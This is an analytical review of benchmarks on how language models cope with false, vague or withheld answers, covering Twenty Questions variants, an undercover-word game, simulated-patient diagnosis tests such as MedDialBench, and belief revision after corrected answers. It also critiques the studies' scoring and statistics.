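The paper defines the score as 1 if the model never returned from the wrong path and 0 otherwise, so a high score should be bad. But its results treat high scores as good, and GPT-4 has the highest, at 75.0. The definition can't be right as written, because it would mean that GPT-4 stayed on the wrong path in 75% of games. Its accuracy in the same comparison was 68.4%, and a model can't stay on the wrong path and answer correctly in the same game. The paper must have reversed the scale somewhere, and the scores make sense as the percentage of games in which the model did not stay misled.

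On this reading, nine of the 11 models backtracked more often than they made a correct final guess. This comparison uses the accuracies for three false answers.

| Model | Returned to the right path | Correct final guess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude 2 | 74.4% | 61.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.8% | 55.2% |
| Falcon-180B | 67.4% | 37.2% |
| BLOOM-176B | 55.6% | 58.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 28.9% | 8.0% |

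In at least 30% of its games, Falcon-180B got back on track but still lost. It may have run out of questions, or it may have had enough information but failed to infer the target. A method used by Huang and colleagues could distinguish these explanations. They gave the same completed Twenty Questions dialogue to several models and asked each to name the target, and stronger models did so more reliably. If a stronger model could name the target from Falcon-180B's lost games, then Falcon-180B had enough information but didn't draw the conclusion.

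The figures for BLOOM-176B show that either some judgments are wrong or the two columns come from different games. A model that names the target has not followed the wrong path to the end, so the first figure should never be lower than the second. BLOOM-7B has the same problem, with 6.6% and 9.5%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that judging recovery is complex and partly subjective, but they don't report that people checked GPT-4's judgments.

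### The human comparison

People came third in the overall ranking, with an average accuracy of 74.2% across the three modes, behind GPT-4 (77.5%) and Claude 2 (75.0%). The human figure averages the results of the best performer in each mode, so it doesn't describe a typical person. Chen and colleagues had nine volunteers play three games each, then assigned the top three scorers to hard mode, the middle three to medium and the bottom three to easy. They divided 1,000 targets among the volunteers.

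Picking the best of three people after seeing their scores overstates how well people do on average. Because the strongest players had the hardest games, the human scores also understate how much harder the hard mode is. GPT-4's 3.3-point lead over people is too small to mean much. If the targets were divided evenly, each volunteer played about 111 games, which gives the human average a standard error of roughly 2.4 points.

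### Problems with the study

In BrainKing, GPT-4 answered the questions, judged the backtracking and was also one of the models tested. This might have given it an advantage, because two copies of the same model would tend to agree about unclear cases, such as whether a guitar counts as large. BrainKing provides no direct evidence of this, and Claude 2 beat GPT-4 in easy mode. Still, GPT-4 took the lead only when the hint was harder or when it had supplied false answers itself.

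The choice of answerer can change which model scores higher. In the Twenty Questions games that Huang and colleagues ran in 2026, GPT-5 identified 54% of 111 common targets when GPT-5-mini answered, and Gemini 3 Flash identified 48%. When a Qwen model answered, GPT-5 scored 40% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 46%. These results don't establish that models do better with an answerer from their own family, since a Qwen questioner scored 28% with GPT-5-mini and 27% with the Qwen answerer.

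The warning in the hard-mode prompt makes the results harder to interpret. A strong model could use it to distrust the answers to detailed questions, so GPT-4 might have lost more than 4.1 points without it. In real conversations, people who mix things up rarely say so beforehand. For a weak model, the longer prompt could itself lower the score. Testing the models with the warning and true answers, and again with false answers and no warning, would separate these effects.

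Some failures had little to do with misleading answers. In the published guitar games, LLaMA2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B broke the rules in all three modes by asking questions like "What is this musical instrument?" or answering their own questions. Vicuna-33B was told after its first hard-mode question that the target was a string instrument, but its last three questions were about keyboard, vocal and reed instruments. BLOOM-7B does seem to have been misled. After being told that the instrument had a bow and did not have six strings, it guessed a cello as its final answer.

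Chen and colleagues also don't report how many false answers each model received. The answerer can give a false answer from the similar entity only when a question has different answers for the two entities, so a model that asks vague questions or guesses early may never receive the second false answer.

Some of the published averages are impossible under the stated scoring. A game counts as 30 rounds if the model doesn't identify the target within 20 questions, and a successful game can count as 20 at most. GPT-4 succeeded in 62.5% of games with four false answers, so its average could not exceed:

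0.625 × 20 + 0.375 × 30 = 23.75

The reported average is 24.5. Ten of the 66 combinations of model and condition fail the same check, and BLOOM-176B exceeds the maximum by the most, with 27.4 rounds against 24.65. The accuracies may include wins that should not have counted if some games continued past question 20, but they could still be right if the mistake is only in the averages.

The overall ranking also mixes two versions of hard mode, which is supposed to have two false answers. GPT-4's 77.5% accuracy is the average of its easy, medium and three-false-answer results. With two false answers, the average would be 81.0%. The rounds in the same ranking come from the games with two. Using two throughout would barely change the order (GPT-3.5 and BLOOM-176B would swap places on accuracy), but it isn't clear how many false answers the human players faced.

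These problems cast little doubt on the general finding that more false answers led to lower accuracy, since every model's accuracy fell at each step from zero to two, three and four false answers. The size of GPT-4's advantage is much less certain.

### How much of the decline was unavoidable?

*Sequence prediction under a lying oracle* (2026) notes that even an ideal questioner needs more questions when some answers are false. But lower accuracy would be unavoidable only if 20 questions were too few.

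With two false answers, 20 questions can guarantee success among at most 4,969 candidates. That is about half of BrainKing's full list, and the narrow hint would normally leave far fewer. With four false answers, the limit is 169. Common musical instruments probably number fewer than that, but a large category such as food might exceed it.

Suppose the hint leaves 50 candidates. This number is invented, but 5.6 perfect questions could separate about that many, and GPT-4 averaged 5.6 questions in easy mode. The counting rule then gives these minimum numbers of questions.

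| False answers | Minimum questions for 50 candidates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 18 |

All of these fit within the limit of 20, so by this standard an ideal questioner could have avoided the whole decline. It could use all its questions and then choose the candidate that contradicted the fewest answers, without knowing in advance how many would be false.

But the models asked ordinary questions about size, use and appearance, which are less efficient than an ideal questioner's. If they needed one and a half times as many questions, a ratio assumed here for illustration, they would need about 18 to guarantee a win with two false answers and 27 with four, though a player can win many games without that guarantee. On this assumption, most of the loss from two false answers was avoidable, including Claude 2's 17 points, but some of the loss from four may not have been.

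To outvote two false answers, a player also needs five questions that distinguish the target from the similar entity, and to outvote four, the player needs nine. For a guitar and a violin, the player could ask about the bow, frets, number of strings, playing position and use in rock music. Some pairs have far fewer obvious differences, so the same number of false answers could be harder to outvote.

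### Undercover-word games

BrainKing took the idea of a confusable pair from a party game called Who Is Undercover. Most players get the same secret word, and one or more undercover players get a similar one. Nobody knows which group they are in. Players take turns describing their word, then vote out whoever they think has the different one. Chen and colleagues considered the game too subjective for a good test and used yes-or-no questions instead.

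*Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses the party game itself. Its test, CK-Arena, has four civilians and two undercover players. The civilians win if they remove both undercover players, and the undercover players win once the sides are equal in number. Other language models, with some human correction, check that each description fits the speaker's own word and adds something new.

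The undercover players' descriptions are misleading in much the same way as BrainKing's false answers. If the civilians have "tiger" and an undercover player has "lion", the undercover player might say that the animal lives in prides, which is true of lions but false of tigers. But undercover players must describe their own word truthfully. One human player who had "shark" worked out that the others had "whale" and said that the animal breathes through its lungs. The judges removed the player because this is false of sharks.

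The first six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, won 64% to 69% of their games as civilians and 27% to 36% as undercover players. The differences between models are small, and the ranking changed with the type of word. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked last with nouns but first with verbs, where it won 68% of its civilian games and 73% of its undercover games. The verb percentages are consistent with only about 30 games for this model, so the reversal may not hold with more games.

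One experiment suggests that a similar entity is easier to detect when it is described in specific terms. Xu and colleagues forced a Qwen model to give either very vague or very specific descriptions. As an undercover player, it won 36% of games both when it chose how specific to be and when it stayed vague, but only 20% when it was specific, apparently because specific facts about the wrong thing gave it away. Being vague lowered its win rate as a civilian from 69% to 52%. In BrainKing, by contrast, the questioner can ask for a specific fact at any point.

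CK-Arena's wider ranking covers 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 is in the top group. Models trained to reason at length had no clear advantage, and DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than ordinary models from the same series. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the game measures knowledge of concepts rather than strategy. They also turned descriptions from the games into 5,733 separate questions, such as which of two similar words a description fits better. Models that answered these well tended to win more games, with a rank correlation of about 0.87.

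Rules unrelated to being misled can still decide individual games. In a game with tigers and lions, both undercover players had almost named the lion by mentioning prides. A civilian, DeepSeek-V3, then described the tiger as a solitary hunter that relies on strength and agility. The judges found this too similar to earlier descriptions and removed DeepSeek-V3. That left two players on each side, so the undercover players won.

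The human results are a weak basis for comparison here too. Participants kept only the games with words they felt familiar with, and Xu and colleagues describe the resulting score as a lower limit on human performance.

CK-Arena can't replace BrainKing as a measure of the harm done by a similar entity. Every CK-Arena game contains undercover players, so there is no baseline for how well the civilians would judge the descriptions without them. The players also can't question one another. Two related tests have other aims. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) puts one spy among six players to study how models infer each other's intentions. *Multicultural Spyfall* (2026) compares models across languages in a five-player game and records how often they give away the secret.

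### Results from newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun BrainKing with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent results are from the truthful Twenty Questions games by Huang and colleagues. GPT-5's scores of 54% and 40% in those games are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 82.9% in BrainKing, because GPT-5 received no category as a hint. GPT-4's 51.2% with the broadest hint is a closer match, although the targets and answerers still differ. On a separate set of general objects, GPT-5 identified 42% when GPT-5-mini answered its questions and 34% when the Qwen model did.

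Huang and colleagues leave noisy and inconsistent answers to future work, so it is unknown whether newer models would handle a false answer about the last few candidates better than GPT-4 did.

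## Which does more harm: vague, withheld or false answers?

In theory, false answers do the most harm because they take the most questions to repair. With 100 candidates, allowing for one false answer raises the minimum from seven questions to 11, because the questioner doesn't know which answer to distrust. A single "maybe" adds only one question, because the questioner knows it learned nothing and can ask something else. Withheld facts are harder to rank because the harm depends on whether the questioner knows something is missing. If a patient admits to holding something back, the doctor needs one more question, but if the patient silently leaves out a symptom, the doctor has no reason to ask about it.

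BrainKing tested only false answers. MedDialBench, the test with simulated patients, compares all three kinds, and its results follow the expected order. On average, false answers lowered the models' accuracy more than twice as much as withheld answers did, and vague answers did not lower it.

### How MedDialBench works

Luo and colleagues started with 107 cases from practical medical exams. GPT-5.2 turned each case into 8 to 16 facts that a patient could report, such as when a pain began, and left out laboratory results and physical findings. The researchers kept the 85 cases that at least one of the five tested models could diagnose with a cooperative patient.

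Claude Opus 4.5 played the patients, giving only the main complaint at first and then following a script written for the case. The model under test played the doctor, asking questions for up to 20 turns and then naming a diagnosis. A Qwen model judged whether the diagnosis was correct. Its judgments agreed closely with those of a second judge (kappa = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

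The scripts vary how clearly patients speak, how much they disclose, how well they understand their illness, how consistent their story is and how they treat the doctor. Each of the five dimensions has a moderate and an extreme level, which makes ten difficult behaviours. Adding six pairs of extreme behaviours and one cooperative patient gives 17 configurations. Running each configuration on 85 cases with five models gives 7,225 dialogues.

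The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses with a cooperative patient (the clean condition) and with five kinds of difficult patient. Incoherent patients give disjointed, off-target replies, and patients in denial dispute real signs of illness.

| Model | Cooperative | Vague | Incoherent | Withholding | Denial | Fabricating | Retained share, fabricating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
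| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6 | 89.4 | 92.9 | 76.5 | 83.5 | 60.0 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 74.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 55.3 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1 | 69.4 | 72.9 | 62.4 | 55.3 | 54.1 | 73% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4 | 72.9 | 76.5 | 63.5 | 62.4 | 49.4 | 71% |
| Average | 78.8 | 79.5 | 81.2 | 68.9 | 68.5 | 56.5 | 72% |

Fabrication lowered accuracy by 18.8 to 30.6 percentage points and was the only behaviour with a statistically significant effect on all five models. Withholding had a significant effect on DeepSeek and Gemini, and denial on GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. Vagueness and incoherence had no significant effect on any model, though 85 cases are too few to detect small losses. For example, Claude correctly diagnosed eight fewer cases when patients withheld facts, and that difference was not significant. A large loss from vagueness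 or incoherence is unlikely, because average accuracy was slightly higher with vague and incoherent patients than with cooperative ones.

The amount of false information also mattered. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.1 points when patients occasionally contradicted themselves and 22.4 points when they fabricated throughout. Denial lowered it by 10.3 points, about as much as withholding. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because denial mostly removes a true fact, while fabrication replaces it with a false story.

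### Why fabrication does more harm

Luo and colleagues measured coverage, the share of each patient's true facts that came out in the conversation, to find out whether the doctor models lacked facts or reasoned badly from them. Average coverage was about 76% with cooperative patients. Fabrication lowered coverage by only six points but accuracy by 22.4. Withholding lowered coverage slightly more, by about eight points, but accuracy much less, by 9.9.

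The models therefore got most of the true facts from patients who fabricated answers, yet still reached the wrong diagnosis. The researchers infer that fabrication distorts the models' reasoning, whereas withholding mainly deprives them of information. In one case of withholding, a patient with the bleeding disorder haemophilia hid bruises, swollen joints and a family history of the disease. The models attributed the bleeding to a tooth extraction, which was reasonable given what they had been told.

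If this is right, asking more questions should recover withheld facts but do little against invented ones. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek used 17 to 18 turns with cooperative patients, while Claude and Gemini used 9 to 11. When patients both withheld facts and tried to dominate the conversation, coverage fell by 12 to 14 points for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek and by 16 to 18 for Claude and Gemini. When patients gave false information, the judge attributed a wrong diagnosis to that information in 22% to 32% of dialogues, regardless of the number of turns.

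The accuracy figures support this conclusion less clearly. When patients fabricated information, the thorough models lost 18.8 and 20.0 points and the brief ones lost 22.4 and 30.6, so thorough questioning went with smaller losses here too. But when patients withheld information, DeepSeek lost more than Claude, and Qwen, which used about 12 turns with cooperative patients, lost the least. A comparison of five models that differ in many other ways can't settle the question. A better test would give the same model ten turns in one condition and twenty in the other.

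Which questions the doctor asks may matter more than how many. In another case, the patient had a dangerous reaction to the antipsychotic haloperidol, with fever, stiff muscles and confusion. The patient denied real signs and invented a pounding headache and a sore neck, which together with the fever suggested meningitis. Four of the five models diagnosed meningitis, including Gemini and GPT-5.4, which never asked about medication. Claude did ask, learned of the haloperidol and got the diagnosis right.

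### When patients are difficult in two ways

Luo and colleagues test whether two behaviours together do more harm than their separate effects predict by calculating the ratio of observed to expected accuracy. For the expected accuracy, they assume that the share of accuracy retained under each behaviour is the same whether or not the other is present.

For Claude, the retained share is 55.3/77.6 = 0.713 with fabricating patients and 68.2/77.6 = 0.879 with withholding ones. With patients who do both, its expected accuracy is therefore:

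77.6% × 0.713 × 0.879 = 48.6%

Its actual accuracy was 29.4%, so the ratio is 29.4/48.6, or 0.60. A ratio of 1 would mean that the combination did no extra harm.

| Pair of behaviours | Average accuracy | Average observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating and withholding | 40.2% | 0.81 |
| Fabricating and incoherent | 40.9% | 0.70 |
| Fabricating and denial | 37.4% | 0.78 |
| Withholding and dominant | 67.3% | 1.09 |
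| Withholding and incoherent | 69.2% | 0.97 |
| Withholding and denial | 60.0% | 0.99 |

On average, only the pairs that include fabrication did clearly more harm than expected, but models differed. For Gemini, the ratio for fabricating and withholding was 1.04, so combining the two did no extra harm.

Incoherence did no harm by itself, but adding it to fabrication lowered average accuracy from 56.5% to 40.9%, possibly because rambling answers make contradictions harder to notice. Coherence may therefore matter most when some of the answers are false.

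Some of these failures could be due to chance, because a model may fail a case on one attempt and solve it on the next. To check, the researchers looked at cases that a model had solved with a cooperative patient and with each behaviour separately. When the behaviours were combined in pairs, the model failed 35% to 44% of these cases if the pair included fabrication and 11% to 16% if it didn't. Chance should affect both kinds of pair about equally, so it can't explain most of the difference.

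### The vertigo case

One case shows how hidden and invented facts can reinforce each other. A 59-year-old man has benign positional vertigo, a harmless inner-ear condition in which changing head position sets off brief dizziness. The most useful clues are that the episode lasted about three minutes and began when he changed position at bedtime.

All five models diagnosed the patient correctly both when he only fabricated information and when he only withheld it. In the first case, he claimed that the episode had lasted 10 to 15 minutes but later agreed that it was closer to three. In the second, he withheld nine of his 15 facts, including the trigger and the duration, until the doctor asked directly, explained why it mattered and reassured him.

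The patient again exaggerated the duration, this time without volunteering the correct figure, and he also hid the trigger that would have pointed to the inner ear. Four of the five then diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain.

The exception was Qwen 3.5 Plus, the least accurate model with cooperative patients. It asked whether the episode had started immediately after he changed head position, such as by rolling over in bed. His answer revealed the trigger, which fits positional vertigo much better than an interrupted blood supply.

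Two details make the example less convincing. Qwen then carried out a positional test that reproduced the vertigo, although the benchmark excludes physical examinations and the patient's facts included no such result. The paper also describes the fabrications inconsistently. Its main text mentions slurred speech and blurred vision, while the appendix lists contradictory statements about vomiting, duration and recovery. Slurred speech would be much stronger evidence of a problem in the brain, so the two versions differ in how hard they are to recognise as false.

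### How far the results carry over

The finding that vagueness is harmless may depend on how much the patients said. Incoherent patients gave long replies that happened to reveal slightly more facts than cooperative patients' replies did, and the doctor models needed fewer turns with them. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that patients who are both unclear and brief might do more harm.

There is also no common scale of severity, so hiding nine of 15 facts is not obviously equivalent to inventing two or three symptoms. The fabrications tested did more harm than the omissions, but MedDialBench's withholding patients could still give in when the doctor pressed them. A patient who never revealed the decisive fact could do just as much harm as one who invented symptoms.

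One model played all the patients in Luo and colleagues' study. In a similar test, *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) found that switching the patient model changed accuracy by at most two percentage points. But its patients answered strictly from a record, and playing a liar convincingly seems to be harder. When Luo and colleagues tried four models as patients, Claude Opus 4.5 followed all nine scripted behaviours and the others followed between two and six. A model that followed fewer of them would probably have made fabrication look less harmful.

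The judges were also less reliable at deciding whether false information had caused a wrong diagnosis (a kappa of 0.47) than at deciding whether the diagnosis was correct. This makes the 22% to 32% figures less certain, but doesn't affect the accuracies in the table. The models are also harder to compare because only Gemini had step-by-step reasoning switched on.

It is unclear how closely simulated patients resemble real ones. According to *The Average Patient* (2026), tests of simulated mental-health patients measure whether a rater finds a transcript plausible, but don't compare the answers with those of real people.

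### Vague patients who did lower accuracy

*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) found that unclear communication can also do considerable harm. In the study, seven open-weight models tried to diagnose 300 simulated patients, each with two problems such as poor memory, limited medical vocabulary, anxiety or a tendency to ramble. A separate program checked the patients' replies against their records and rejected invented facts.

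All seven models scored 15.3 to 24.5 points lower than with clear patients. Qwen 2.5 72B fell from 84.5% to 69.2%, keeping 82% of its score, and Mistral 7B fell from 58.0% to 33.5%, keeping 58%. Even a single problem lowered the Qwen model's score by 9.7 points.

Several differences could explain why vagueness did harm in VeriSim but not in MedDialBench. VeriSim tested models from 2023 and 2024. It also limited replies to 50 words, so a rambling patient had less room to describe symptoms. Its categories cover more than vagueness. Some patients initially deny drinking alcohol or insist that they have an illness they read about online. A patient with a poor memory may say that a three-day-old pain began "maybe last week", which is a false answer if the doctor takes it literally.

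The error analysis suggests that vague answers often did harm by leading the model towards other diagnoses. Mansouri and colleagues attribute 43.6% of failures to misdirection, as when a patient with pneumonia talks about a family trip and the model considers travel infections. In another 38.2%, the model didn't clarify an ambiguous phrase such as "sugar problems". In the remaining 18.2%, it committed to a diagnosis too early, particularly when patients withheld symptoms.

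Mohamed and colleagues isolated the effect of wording more cleanly by giving the same facts to patients with different levels of education. Diagnostic accuracy was 7 to 8 points lower with the least educated patients than with the most educated.

### "Maybe" answers in a guessing game

Sakhawat, Sadab and Shahriar (2026), in *AIDG*, found that vague answers were associated with failure in a version of Twenty Questions. In their game AIDG-II, the questioner has 15 questions and one final guess to identify one of 100 common objects. The answerer must reply truthfully with only "yes", "no" or "maybe", and should use "maybe" when a question is ambiguous. The questioner won only 22 of 150 games between six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

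In games the questioner lost, 22.0% of replies were "maybe", compared with 10.7% in games it won. The main text presents these figures as the answerer's win rates, but the appendix defines them as shares of replies. The appendix must be right, because the answerer won 85.3% of all games.

Poor questioning could explain both the "maybe" replies and the losses, because a badly worded question is more likely to get a "maybe". The difference therefore doesn't show that "maybe" caused the losses. A questioner closing in on the target will also tend to get "yes" more often. "Yes" made up 55.3% of replies in games the questioner won and 34.0% in games it lost.

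Vague answers also left the questioner enough information to win. If 22% of 15 replies are "maybe", about 12 are still informative, and seven good questions can separate 100 objects. Nearly half of the losses happened because the questioner guessed an object before its final guess, which was against the rules. Llama 4 Maverick and Granite 8B did so in 72% of their games as questioner, and Qwen3 235B never did.

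In the companion game, AIDG-I, the answerer protects a secret such as "The alarm code ends with 42". It may be evasive or change the subject, but it may not lie. Questioners succeeded in 3.5% of games when they started with no idea of the secret, and in 21.9% when they already knew it and only had to get the answerer to confirm or reveal it. Sakhawat and colleagues did not test a cooperative answerer in either game, so their results can't show how much evasion reduced accuracy.

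### Facts the doctor never asks about

A fact can also be missing because the doctor doesn't ask for it. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who reports a headache that has lasted three weeks and hides nothing. One doctor asks about jaw pain, a tender scalp and vision, and recognizes an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. Another doctor asks the same patient about stress and screen time, and diagnoses a tension headache.

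Missing information can do as much harm as fabricated answers. Mohamed and colleagues tested 15 models, first with a patient's full record and then in conversation with a simulated patient who answered from that record. Accuracy was 13 to 39 percentage points lower in conversation. GPT-4o's accuracy, for instance, fell from 67.5% to 31.6%, and it uncovered only about 10% of the entries in the record.

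Asking more questions did not reliably improve accuracy, which usually levelled off after 6 to 12 turns. Kimi K2.5 had the highest accuracy, 42%, after uncovering only 14% of the entries, while HuatuoGPT uncovered 37% and reached 36% accuracy. A few decisive facts seem to matter more than a complete history. Stopping too early is also a problem outside medicine. Huang and colleagues found that models did this in their logic puzzles and underestimated how many facts were missing.

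### Contradictions and false claims in recorded consultations

Most of these tests use invented patients. *Beyond Idealized Patients* (Li, Jie and colleagues, 2026) instead collects 692 difficult patient statements from real and role-played consultations in English and Chinese. In its test, CPB-Bench, a model reads the conversation up to the difficult statement and writes the doctor's next reply. The reply fails if, for example, it relies on contradictory information without resolving the contradiction.

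| What the patient does | Statements | Failed replies across 11 models | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes contradictory statements | 91 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Makes a false medical claim | 65 | 25 | 3.5% |
| Proposes a self-diagnosis | 275 | 40 | 1.3% |
| Resists care | 261 | 24 | 0.8% |

Failures were uncommon, and GPT-5 had only two. Contradictions caused more than half of them, though they made up only 13% of the statements. In one example, a parent says the baby has had a little millet porridge and then says the baby has had no new foods. When models failed, they often accepted one version without asking which was right. When Li and colleagues continued the 189 failed conversations with a simulated patient, the models corrected only four of the failures.

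CPB-Bench scores one reply rather than the final diagnosis, so it does not show whether the same contradictions lead to a wrong diagnosis. In MedDialBench, occasional contradictions had little effect on diagnosis. Together, the two tests suggest that models often overlook contradictions that do not affect the diagnosis, and are then poorly prepared when a contradiction could change it.

The older models did worse in a stress test of 50 edited dialogues, in which patients reported an abnormal measurement as if nothing were wrong. A patient in one of the original consultations had similarly thought that a blood sugar of 800, several times the normal level, was under control. GPT-4 failed to challenge the patient in 31 of the 50 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in nine and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two. Qwen3 32B failed in 19 without step-by-step reasoning and in four with it. The models could have noticed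 the problem without asking another question, because the measurement was already in the conversation.

*MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares missing and conflicting evidence within the same cases. The benchmark can remove test results, delay them or insert a contradictory finding, such as a positive hepatitis test in a case that otherwise rules the infection out. These changes mainly made models worse at noticing contradictions and updating their diagnoses. The final answers could still appear well supported, so a reader who checked only the last reply might miss the failure.

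### Can a model protect itself?

Telling a model to be suspicious works, but it also causes false alarms. Li and colleagues tried an instruction that described the four kinds of failure and told the model to avoid them. With GPT-4, failures on difficult statements fell from 30 to one, but unnecessary corrections in 352 ordinary dialogues rose from three to 45. GPT-5 paid a lower price. Its failures fell from three to one, and its unnecessary corrections rose from one to six. Asking models to reason step by step often increased the number of failures. (GPT-4o labelled the results in this experiment and agreed with human reviewers about 78% of the time, so small differences mean little.)

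Another approach is to keep several explanations open. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) presents a method for diagnosing technical faults, such as a water pump that sometimes fails to start. The method lists possible causes, looks for an observation that would count against the leading one, and asks the user about it. If the user says "I think the valve is faulty", the method treats this as another possible cause rather than as evidence.

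The method also prevents any single answer from changing the relative weight of two causes by more than a factor of two, which is equivalent to assuming that a third of answers are wrong. In the three-cat example, where the assumed error rate was 10%, one answer changed the odds by a factor of nine. The lower limit reduces the harm a single false answer can do to a true cause, but it also makes the method learn more slowly from true answers.

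On 100 cases from technical forums, the method scored 79.2 out of 100 for how close its diagnosis came to the reported fault, compared with 72.8 for a model that only reasoned and asked questions. The method's score fell to 74.0 without the step that looks for evidence against the leading cause, but only to 78.5 without the weights, so the questions seem to have contributed more than the weights.

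Marozzo and Liò also added a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user to ten cases. The score fell from 80.0 to 76.0, and the method chose the suggested cause in two of the cases. Ten cases is a very small sample, and the researchers didn't give the same suggestions to the simpler methods, so it isn't known whether keeping rival causes under consideration limited the drop. The users only guessed at causes. If they had reported false observations, the method would have counted those as evidence.

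*Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a related method, REFINE, in which a separate step checks whether the evidence collected fully supports the proposed diagnosis. If it doesn't, the model asks more questions. This should help when facts are missing, but it may not help against fabrication, because convincing false answers support the wrong diagnosis.

*The Average Patient* explains that human specialists also recognize invented illness by looking for very rare symptoms, unlikely combinations of symptoms and implausible severity. But the fabricated headache and sore neck in the haloperidol case would probably pass these checks, because they are typical of meningitis.

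Luo and colleagues therefore recommend comparing what patients say with examinations, laboratory results and medical records, although they didn't test this. The program that kept VeriSim's patients truthful suggests how well such checks could work. Given the patient's complete record, it caught 71 of 79 fabricated claims and wrongly rejected five of 121 true ones. A real doctor's records are less complete, so these figures are optimistic. The eight fabrications it missed all resembled something in the record, such as an invented drug from the same class as one the patient took.

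## Can models change course when an earlier answer proves wrong?

A doctor may have already drawn conclusions from a patient's answer by the time a medical record shows that the answer was false. Belief revision is the task of undoing only those conclusions.

A number-guessing game shows what changing course involves. The target is 6, and the questioner knows only that it lies between 1 and 8. It asks whether the number is greater than 4 and gets a truthful yes, which leaves 5, 6, 7 and 8. It asks whether the number is odd and gets a false yes, which leaves 5 and 7. It then asks whether the number is greater than 6. The truthful no leaves only 5, but the answerer adds that its second answer was wrong and the number is even.

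| What the questioner does with the correction | Numbers left |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 5 |
| Replaces only the false answer | 6 |
| Also discards the answer that came after the false one | 6, 8 |
| Discards all the earlier answers | 2, 4, 6, 8 |

Ignoring the correction leads to a wrong guess. The last two responses are safe, but they discard true answers and require extra questions. Only the second response finds the target immediately.

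### The executable-games benchmark

Fan and colleagues built 474 games of this general kind. Each is a small program that holds a hidden state, such as a set, a sequence, a tree or a network, and answers queries about it. Depending on the game, the model must deduce the state from known rules, work out a rule from examples, or find the most likely cause of an outcome. Each game has five levels of difficulty, for a total of 2,370 instances. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 helped draft over 2,000 sets of rules. The researchers kept those that passed a manual review and were neither too easy nor too hard for these models.

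A program gives the answers, so there is no second language model to make mistakes. The drawback is that one badly formatted message ends the game as a failure.

In the clean condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 74.21% of the instances and Claude 4.5 solved 73.63%, although Claude took nearly twice as many turns. GPT-5.4 solved 81% of the sequence games that required deduction, but only 32% of those that required finding a likely cause.

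In the test of belief revision, the program gave a false reply to the second query and took it back one turn later. In another test, the researchers added irrelevant sentences to the rules and meaningless fragments to the replies. In a third, they started the new game with the whole transcript of a different game still in the conversation. They ran these tests on four models, none of which was Claude. The table gives the percentage of games solved.

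| Model | Clean | Leftover earlier game | Irrelevant text | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.21 | 77.47 | 70.30 | 57.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.17 | 49.66 | 42.84 | 36.69 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 45.49 | 45.84 | 44.19 | 40.21 |
| Qwen3-max | 43.67 | 44.39 | 40.34 | 35.99 |

On average, the corrected answer lowered scores by 10.5 percentage points and the irrelevant text by 3.7, while the leftover game did not lower them. If each test used all 2,370 instances, differences under about three points could be due to chance. DeepSeek's drop from irrelevant text is smaller than that, but all four drops from the corrected answer are well above it.

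The contrast suggests that conversation length is not the main problem. A leftover game adds a lot of text, but the model can ignore all of it because none of it concerns the new game. Irrelevant fragments are harder to ignore because they are mixed in with the evidence. After a correction, the model also has to work out which of its own conclusions still hold.

Failed revision may not explain the whole loss. In the published procedure, the correction arrives with the reply to the model's next query, so a model that submits its final answer straight after the false reply loses before it can learn of the mistake. The results fit this explanation, since the models that won their clean games in fewer turns lost more points. Gemini took the fewest turns (6.8 on average) and lost the most points, DeepSeek took the most turns (13.6) and lost the fewest, and GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-max fell in between.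 But four models are too few to confirm the explanation, and one false answer might do more harm in a short game regardless of when the correction arrives. Fan and colleagues don't report how many games ended before the correction, which would help test the explanation.

### Which answers does a conclusion rest on?

When an earlier answer proves wrong, a model can retract the conclusions that depended on it only if it knows which ones did. Fan and colleagues tested this by giving models the answers to every possible query in a game. After solving the game, the model had to say which answers it could have done without. The researchers then deleted those answers and had it solve the game again.

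Gemini discarded 83% of the answers, and its success rate fell from 70.76% to 48.87%. GPT-5.4 discarded 76%, and its success rate fell from 54.80% to 37.89%. Qwen3-max discarded 62% and fell from 46.25% to 32.97%, while DeepSeek discarded 65% and fell from 42.48% to 18.21%.

A model can safely discard most of the answers if the ones it keeps make the rest redundant, as a yes to "Is it 6?" does in the number game. But the falls in accuracy show that all four models often discarded answers that the remaining ones couldn't replace. Models that fail to identify what supports a correct conclusion will probably also have trouble identifying which conclusions a false answer has affected.

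### Answering too soon

Models sometimes need to correct their own early guesses. Premature commitment means settling on an answer before the evidence is sufficient. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this with MINT, a test that splits 1,035 medical exam cases into pieces and reveals them one at a time. In one version, the 11 models saw the question and the possible answers first. They were told to wait until they had enough information, but they could answer at any point and change the answer later. In the other version, the question came last.

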